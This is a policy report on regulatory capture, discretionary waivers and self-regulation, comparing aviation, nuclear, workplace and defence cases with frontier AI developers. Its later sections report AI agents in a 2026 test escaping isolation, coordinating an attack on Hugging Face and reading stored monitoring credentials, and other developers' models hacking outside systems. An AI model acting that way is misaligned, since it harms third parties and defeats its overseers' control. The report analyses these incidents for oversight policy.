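These figures show which channels came to mind for the experts. They don't measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. Agenda-setting came up in about twice as many interviews as status, but it is not necessarily twice as powerful. The interviews were also about policy in general. Agenda-setting mostly influences policy before a rule exists, whereas an official considering a waiver already has a rule and depends on the developer for information about its systems. Information management and status may therefore matter more for waivers than the counts indicate.

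More recent work is broader but has a similar weakness. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed news articles around large international AI events and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest requires regulatory restraint. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these techniques with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

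News articles are a good source on what companies say in public, but a private request to skip a security test would rarely appear in one. A company that argues openly that a rule is too strict is taking part in ordinary politics. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, Birhane and colleagues would also have to show for each instance that policy moved away from the public interest and that the company's efforts helped move it.

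The national-interest argument is the hardest to judge, because the evidence for it may be secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and officials use the race with China to present safety oversight as a threat to national security. One of its objections is that technical leads don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

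A developer might still have a sound security reason for a waiver, for example if the government urgently needed its model to defend hospitals against a cyberattack. But the need to stay ahead of rival states is a weak reason to skip a test of how well the developer protects its weights. If a rival state steals the weights, the developer loses far more of its lead than it would have lost during several weeks of testing.

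### Strict rules can also serve the industry

Capture can also mean that a regulator asks too much of a firm's rivals, which worried Stigler more than a regulator asking too little of the firm itself. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of competitors. His examples include the federal insurer of bank deposits, which had used its powers to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent.

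A rule can both protect the public and shut out competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but the reforms' costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

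Security requirements for frontier AI could have the same effect. A developer that already has four independent layers of security around its weights has little to change if the law requires four, while a new rival has to build them before it can release anything. But an established firm's support for a strict rule doesn't show that it captured the regulator. The economist Kip Viscusi drew a similar inference about American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and he concluded that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might also have lasted through inertia or public support.

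An established developer benefits most when a rule is strict and it can get a waiver. Suppose every release requires a six-week test, but firms with three years of clean records can skip it. A newcomer can't have three years of records, so it has to wait six weeks longer than an incumbent with a waiver. Any system that rewards a long record gives established firms this kind of advantage, even if the regulator is honest and nobody lobbied for it.

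Politics sometimes favours small firms instead. Under the American oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, where small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them. Frontier AI has few firms, so small developers probably can't count on the same advantage.

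### When the pressure comes from the state

Discretion also gives officials power over developers. Stigler called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry". An official who can grant a waiver can also refuse or revoke one for reasons unrelated to security. A government might hint that a developer will get its waiver once it accepts a military contract, or withdraw one after the chief executive criticises the president. The Yale Journal on Regulation article warned about such trades.

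A developer is especially exposed when officials leave a breach unpunished without recording the decision, because any later official can use the breach as leverage over the company. A formal waiver with a fixed term and published reasons is safer for the developer, because an official who ends it early has to explain why.

A law without waivers would not necessarily protect developers from coercion, because officials could still send inspectors unusually often or punish small breaches severely. Industry can also coerce regulators. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives in because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

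Capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, requires industry to direct the regulation, so coercion by the state doesn't count. But outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart. Suppose a developer gives the government early access to a model for intelligence work and receives a waiver a month later. The developer may have offered the access to get the waiver, or officials may have withheld the waiver until they got the access. In either case, the decision depended on something other than whether the weights were safe.

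## What happened when other regulators relied on trusted firms?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, workplaces and defence contractors have all relied on firms to check themselves, and official investigators later examined the results. The results were worst where a firm knew something important that its regulator could not learn independently. The most encouraging case is a workplace-safety programme in which the regulator visits firms before trusting them, although nobody has shown that the programme makes them safer.

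### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines may fly it, and it has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 of its employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. These employees stayed on Boeing's payroll and answered to Boeing's managers. Delegation did not waive any safety standards for the aircraft, but the FAA gave up the independence of many of the checks.

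The FAA had practical reasons to delegate safety checks to manufacturers. It has never employed enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Congress also pressed the agency to delegate more, including in a law passed in October 2018, a few weeks before the first 737 MAX crash.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During development, it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but MCAS could still act on a single sensor's reading.

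On 29 October 2018, after a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX until it crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing another 157 people.

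The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had understood too little about the MCAS software to check Boeing's work on it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee published an investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. Their report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of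 the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived undue pressure in their work, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress responded by narrowing delegation without ending it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and set penalties for managers who interfere with delegated staff. The Act restricted delegating work on critical new design features until the FAA has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions, including those about how pilots will react. The FAA had already taken back the final certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019. It returned only part of that work in September 2025, when it let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks.

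The two crashes do not show that delegation is more dangerous than having government engineers do all the certification work, because nobody knows whether those engineers would have prevented them. US airlines became very safe while the FAA was delegating heavily, and an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary recommended in January 2020 that the agency keep delegating. Government staff can also be misled. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived a group of FAA employees about MCAS.

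The 737 MAX case is stronger evidence against relying on a firm's record when its product has changed. Boeing had built 737s for half a century, but that experience gave little basis for judging software that earlier models did not have, and the company changed the software after the FAA had begun to review it.

### Davis-Besse: fewer inspections for a "good performer"

For years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out fewer inspections at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio because its operator, FirstEnergy, was in good standing. In late 2001, the NRC also let FirstEnergy postpone an inspection. In March 2002, soon after that inspection began, workers discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

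The reactor's lid was about six inches thick, and the cavity went through nearly all of it. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held the water in, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

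*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined how the NRC had missed this. It found that the NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy a good performer during the years when the corrosion was probably under way. Officials therefore asked fewer questions about the plant and discussed it less at their regional meetings. They sent inspectors to troubled plants instead, as a regulator that focuses on poor performers would. The post of senior engineer responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant for about 19 months between mid-1997 and mid-2000.

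The inspectors who remained saw signs of the leak but did not know what they meant. GAO lists several:

- After a repair in 1999, the plant lost between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons of coolant a minute from unidentified sources, compared with about 0.06 a few years earlier. The NRC's limit was one gallon, so nobody pursued the difference.
- Workers had seldom needed to clean acid deposits off the building's air coolers before 1998. They did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
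- Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust.
- In 2000 the company photographed rust-coloured acid on the vessel lid. An official said he had shown the pictures to one of the NRC's inspectors, who did not remember them but said he would have assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with the problem before restarting the reactor.

The NRC also trusted FirstEnergy to do what it had promised. In 1999 it cited the company for weaknesses in its programme for controlling acid corrosion. Inspectors judged the company's completed and planned improvements adequate but never inspected the remaining work, because they assumed the company had done it. The following year the NRC dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting such programmes. From April 2000 until workers found the cavity, every rating of the plant was green, the best colour on the NRC's scale.

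In 2004 the NRC's inspector general, Bell, wrote in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that an agency memorandum had acknowledged an institutional failure during the plant's shutdown in April 2000. GAO blamed other factors as well as trust. Inspectors lacked training on acid corrosion, staff passed on too little of what they saw, and even a fully staffed inspection team might have missed the signs. But a good rating made each fault harder to correct because it gave officials a reason not to look again.

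### Davis-Besse: the postponed inspection

The inspection that FirstEnergy postponed was meant to find a different danger, cracks running around the tubes that pass through the vessel lid. Other plants had discovered such cracks, which could eventually eject a tube and drain cooling water from the reactor. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of 12 reactors that already had cracks, or were highly likely to develop them, to inspect by 31 December or explain why waiting would be safe.

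FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. The NRC's inspector general described what followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). The company argued that it could operate safely until the refuelling, and it told officials how much an extra shutdown would cost. The NRC's staff were not persuaded, because all six similar reactors had turned out to have cracks. They drafted an order to close the plant, and the director of reactor regulation forwarded it, writing that it was unacceptable for a reactor to run beyond December without the inspection.

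Eleven days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. The company offered to shut down by 16 February, to lower the cooling water temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit and to do less maintenance that would put safety systems out of action. It also promised extra training and staff for an emergency.

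Between 12 and 16 officials met to consider the offer, and the inspector general found that they voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people chose the order. In the second, they considered only whether a tube ejection or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC accepted the offer, although its staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly satisfy four of the agency's five safety principles. Nobody took minutes, and the agency took a year to write down its reasons.

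The second standard was easier for the company to meet than the first. The draft order would have closed the plant because nobody could give reasonable assurance that it was safe, but the second vote let it run because nobody expected an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected to this shift in the burden of proof. GAO said the NRC wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, but could not have obtained that proof while the plant was running.

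The NRC's commissioners rejected most of the criticism. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the original notice had always allowed operators to justify a later date. He pointed out that the tube cracks were within the range the staff had predicted and posed no immediate danger, and that nobody knew about the corrosion when the staff made the decision. He also denied the inspector general's finding that a wish to save the company money had largely driven the decision. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's promises in detail.

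Meserve was right that a later discovery does not make an earlier judgement unreasonable. The staff had considered the cracks carefully and were correct about them. But his defence is weaker on whether the decision was based on sound evidence. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the NRC's risk estimate. The estimate was probably too low, yet it was still above the level the NRC normally accepted. Because the NRC had documented so little, GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable. In January 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

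The case is also poor evidence that granting FirstEnergy a few extra weeks nearly caused a disaster. An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, in which case most of the damage existed before the company asked for more time. In 2007 the NRC learned that consultants thought the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If they were right, the postponement mattered far more and the earlier inspections less. But FirstEnergy had commissioned their analysis for a dispute with its insurer, and it is hard to reconcile with years of rust and acid deposits.

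Officially, the delay didn't depend on the company's reputation either, since the guidance the staff used for the decision took no account of past performance. The harm came earlier, when FirstEnergy's good standing led to fewer of the inspections that might have made the request for a delay look much less reasonable.

### Exempting the safest workplaces

In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began exempting workplaces with good safety systems from routine inspections through its Voluntary Protection Programs. To join, a workplace normally needs an injury rate below its industry's average, and it must pass an on-site evaluation. Members must still follow all the safety rules. OSHA still inspects them after deaths, serious accidents and formal complaints from workers, and it re-evaluates those in the top tier every three to five years.

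OSHA reports that the rate of injuries serious enough to disrupt a worker's normal duties is, on average, 52 percent lower among the programme's members than in their industries. This is weak evidence that the programme reduces injuries, because workplaces with high injury rates cannot join.

A small example shows how much selection alone could explain. If an industry has ten factories, five with two injuries a year for every hundred workers and five with six, the industry average is four. When two of the safer factories join the programme, members will have half the average injury rate even if membership changes nothing. Members might also have become safer while preparing to join, or less safe once the routine inspections stopped, and the 52 percent figure would not show either change.

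A fair test would assign membership or inspections at random. Nobody has done this for the Voluntary Protection Programs, but California's workplace regulator chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared the inspected firms with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injury claims and 26 percent lower injury costs. These firms were in high-hazard industries, so the best-run factories might gain less from an inspection. Still, the result is a reason to think routine inspections have some value.

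GAO, the audit office, mainly criticised OSHA for being unable to tell whether the programme worked. In a 2009 report, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, GAO noted that membership had roughly doubled in five years, to more than 2,100 workplaces, although OSHA had set no goals or measures for the programme's performance. In the records GAO reviewed, 12 percent of sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. Some workplaces had stayed in the programme after a worker died, even though serious safety failures had contributed to the death. OSHA did not require its regional offices to document their responses to these deaths, so its headquarters could not check them.

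These findings show that the programme kept some members it should have questioned, but not that members were more dangerous than similar workplaces outside it. Another reason the injury figures may be too favourable is that a firm has an incentive to record fewer injuries if it could lose its status when its injury rate rises. The programme also saves less of inspectors' time than it appears to, because OSHA's staff have to evaluate applicants and revisit existing members.

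The Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar with Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009. Members promised environmental improvements beyond what the law required. In return, the agency treated them as a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some administrative requirements. In 2007, the agency's inspector general examined a sample of 30 members and found that only two had kept all their commitments, although most had better compliance records than their industries' averages. In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Coglianese and Nash concluded that members were more willing than similar facilities to engage with government and local communities, but that their environmental performance was not clearly better. The programme may therefore have rewarded firms for maintaining a good relationship with the regulator.

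### Defence contractors who graded themselves

American defence contractors often hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Contractors with such information had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements by the end of 2017. The Pentagon generally accepted a contractor's word that it met them or had a plan to do so. Even a company with no record could vouch for itself, so this trust did not depend on a good record.

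Besides the technical faults described earlier, the 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors poorly protected the sensitive information the rules were meant to safeguard, according to Mitch and colleagues.

A later case shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The 246-point error might have begun as an honest misreading of the rules, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure with the Pentagon until June 2023, almost a year after learning of it and three months after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

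The Pentagon replaced this arrangement with a programme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under its 2024 rule, the requirements depend on how sensitive a contractor's information is. The Pentagon expected a little over a third of some 221,000 companies to need an assessment by an accredited private assessor or, for the most sensitive work, by the government. The others would continue to assess themselves, with a senior executive affirming the result every year.

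The new programme has its own waiver provisions. In very limited circumstances, a senior procurement official can leave the assessment requirement out of a contract, though the contractor must still meet the underlying security requirements. The waiver applies to a purchase rather than to a favoured company. This is tighter than the old system, but the Pentagon is again relying on the contractor's word for that contract.

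A contractor that narrowly fails an assessment can receive a conditional pass if it scores at least 80 percent of the maximum and already meets the requirements that cannot be delayed. It must correct the remaining faults within 180 days or lose its status. The regulator then knows exactly which protections are missing and for how long, which it would not know if it had skipped the assessment.

The 2019 audit shows that a contractor's signed statement was poor evidence that it had the controls it claimed. The audit does not establish how many other contractors had similar faults, or whether spies exploited them. It is also too early to say whether outside assessment has improved contractors' security, because the Pentagon scheduled the main round of assessments to begin only in November 2026.

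### The pattern across security regimes

Mitch and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in American security regimes. They say their sample includes seven regimes, although one of their tables lists eight. The sample covers chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards.

Other regulators concluded that even well-meaning firms need independent checks, and not only to catch offenders. In many of these regimes, auditors also explain how a general rule applies to a particular firm and help it find weaknesses before an attacker does. A firm that skips an audit avoids some inconvenience but loses this advice, and the loss may be greatest for a firm that means to comply and wrongly believes it already does.

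The electricity industry's reliability rules once relied on goodwill. After a 1965 power failure affected more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body that wrote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body itself asked for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

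More checking may not help, however, if the regulator cannot do it competently. Firms may bypass the checks, or pass them without showing much about their security. The government's scheme for authorising cloud services could not keep up with the number of applicants, and Mitch and colleagues note that some federal agencies responded to the delays by using uncertified services. The regulator for chemical plants did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants found that the standards no longer applied to them. Health officials audited the protection of patient records, but a 2024 review found the audits too narrow to assess it properly.

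Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security, so their conclusion about audits covers only compliance with rules. Firms that follow sensible security rules probably suffer fewer breaches, but the comparison did not measure that.

### Where leniency held up and where it failed

None of these cases is a clean experiment, but they differ in ways that help to explain their results.

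| Case | What the regulator relaxed | Checks that remained | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Independence of many design checks | FAA review of the work it kept | Two crashes |
| Davis-Besse | Number of inspections, and the date of one | On-site inspectors and reports from the company | The postponed inspection |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Routine inspections | Entry evaluation, return visits, inspections after deaths and complaints | A review of OSHA's files |
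| Performance Track | Priority for routine inspections, some paperwork | Members' reports and some site visits | An audit of a sample |
| Defence contractors | Outside checks of cybersecurity | A duty to report cyber incidents | An audit of a sample |

Self-attestation by defence contractors was the clearest failure, because the 2019 audit found the required protections missing. Delegation failed on the 737 MAX, though not across aviation as a whole. The light inspections at Davis-Besse failed, but the judgement that the tubes would hold until February proved correct. The Voluntary Protection Programs have the best record, but only in that members report low injury rates and nobody has shown that the exemption made their workplaces more dangerous. Performance Track's members had mostly good compliance records, but the agency got few of the extra improvements it had been promised.

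One difference between the regulators is whether they checked a firm before trusting it. OSHA's staff visit a workplace before exempting it and return later, whereas the Pentagon accepted contractors' own statements from the start. The NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse all along, but they also needed the knowledge to recognise corrosion and a reason to suspect it.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A badly injured worker usually knows it and can complain, which may bring an inspector to a workplace that is otherwise exempt. Nobody could see the acid eating into the reactor lid, and a contractor may never notice that someone has copied its drawings. The theft of an AI model's weights is more like these last two cases than like an injury, so a regulator could not count on complaints or accidents to reveal that an exemption had failed.

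Mistakes by the FAA also put far more people at risk than mistakes by OSHA. If OSHA wrongly trusts one factory, the danger is mostly to the people who work there, and OSHA can end the exemption after the first serious accident. One mistaken FAA approval covered every 737 MAX in service, and even after the first crash the agency did not act in time to prevent the second.

These cases probably make trust look worse than it is, because disasters attract investigators and uneventful decisions do not. Congress held hearings on the 737 MAX, but it doesn't hold them on parts that a manufacturer's employees approved correctly. The audits of defence contractors and health-care providers are somewhat better evidence, since they examined firms that had not just suffered a famous disaster and still found widespread faults. Uneventful cases can also make trust look better than it is, because some problems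 have not been found yet. Davis-Besse would have counted as a success for lighter inspection until March 2002, when the damage to its reactor was discovered.

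## Have frontier AI developers shown that they can be trusted with less oversight?

Frontier AI developers have shown that they will often admit a failure and make large sacrifices to fix it, but not that they reliably notice failures on their own or that they will keep their own safety rules when those rules become inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened rules they had written for themselves, and in 2026 AI systems that several developers were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

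### Anthropic's rule on insiders

Since 2023 Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Until 2026 the policy tied dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a standard for protecting model weights from thieves such as criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

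About a week before that release, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, including the employees best placed to steal the weights, who had access to the systems that process them.

Anthropic explains in its changelog that it thought the main danger at this level, help with making weapons, would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered these people more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal the weights. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they would not change the risk much. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision".

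This reasoning works for an employee who steals a model for private use, but less well for one who publishes the weights, because a single theft would then give anyone an unguarded model. RAND's SL3 also covers insiders, so a regulator that accepted ASL-3 in its place would get less protection.

Anthropic may have made the change then because it was examining the standard more closely before applying it, or because it found that it could not meet the old version. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company did not have to persuade anyone else that the change was safe. A regulator reviewing the change could at least have asked how many employees it affected.

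Something similar had happened in 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be right, and the company deserves credit for reporting its own lapses, but it alone judged how serious they were.

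### The end of the pause pledge

In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

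Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

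Anthropic's policy recommends that developers have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In its own plan for such models, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, though it may do more.

Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. It says it will delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The delay would last until the company could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay development to match its rivals' safeguards if it had strong evidence that all of them could make such a case.

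In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. In practice, Anthropic has gone further than this requirement, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already reviewed several of the reports.

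If a waiver goes wrong, a regulator can no longer fall back on Anthropic's promise to stop. Withdrawing the promise in advance is more honest than breaking it later, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure offers little protection. But the withdrawal may also have legal consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that policies like this one have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Where a law holds a developer to its own published policy, the developer can loosen its legal duty by revising the policy.

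### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Preparedness Framework. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to reduce its required safeguards if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would release no model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar clause in a footnote.

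OpenAI argues that a rival's unguarded model makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm. The Decoder notes that overall risk must not increase when OpenAI adjusts its safeguards in response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

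These conditions would do a lot of good if someone other than OpenAI applied them. OpenAI decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable when it stands to lose customers to that rival. If several developers have such clauses, each can also use another's adjustment to justify its own, just as one waiver can become a precedent for the next.

Companies also interpret their own rules. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after OpenAI models had reportedly operated on their own for days during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's interpretation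 may have been correct in February, but it is not final. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for not following its own published framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

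OpenAI had received warnings before the attack, according to its own technical report, which Axios summarises in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

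Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the police and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public learned of the first warning only when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about three months after the company's staff had seen the warning.

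Incomplete monitoring was part of the problem. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and test runs in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* goes further, reporting that OpenAI had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI also found that some of its training may have encouraged the behaviour by rewarding models that got results through methods they were not supposed to use.

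The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

### Other developers' incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. Other admissions followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

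These admissions came only after an outside victim had made the problem public. The other developers may have searched their records because of the Hugging Face news and found incidents they had missed, or they may have already known about the incidents and decided this was a good time to disclose them. Either way, a regulator that relied on their reports would have heard little before July.

Earlier, in February and March 2026, the outside research group METR had assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder. Most of these were presumably far less serious than a break-in, but they show that the problem was not limited to one careless firm.

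The number of incidents is disputed. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The 80 may include minor faults.

A regulator also can't simply compare developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Lighter treatment for developers with few reported incidents would therefore reward them for not looking for incidents or not reporting them, much as heavy fines discourage firms from reporting violations in Livernois and McKenna's model.

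### Pauses and withheld releases

The best evidence in the developers' favour is that they have slowed their own work and put computing power into monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

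Actions like these are better evidence than a policy document because they set a company back against its rivals. They also weaken the claim that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone, even for a few weeks. But OpenAI paused training after Hugging Face had exposed the attack, while customers, reporters and state prosecutors were all watching. The pause is good evidence of how OpenAI behaves after a public failure, though much weaker evidence of how it would behave during a waiver, when fewer people would be watching.

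The decision to shelve the release is more informative, because OpenAI acted on a fault that its own tests had found. But the company made that decision under heavy scrutiny, about two months after its worst safety failure, and a single decision made in those conditions can't show how it usually acts.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

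After a first visit of only two days, the investigators told OpenAI that the data it had given them were incomplete. The company invited them back twice and gave them more. OpenAI cooperated, but the public got a fuller account only because independent investigators noticed that data were missing.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They could not look into the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to fix the problems. They did not check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the investigators' report noted it.

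METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledged that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about future invitations.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies have carried out these pledges quite differently.

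Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged messages or, in general, the design of the models.

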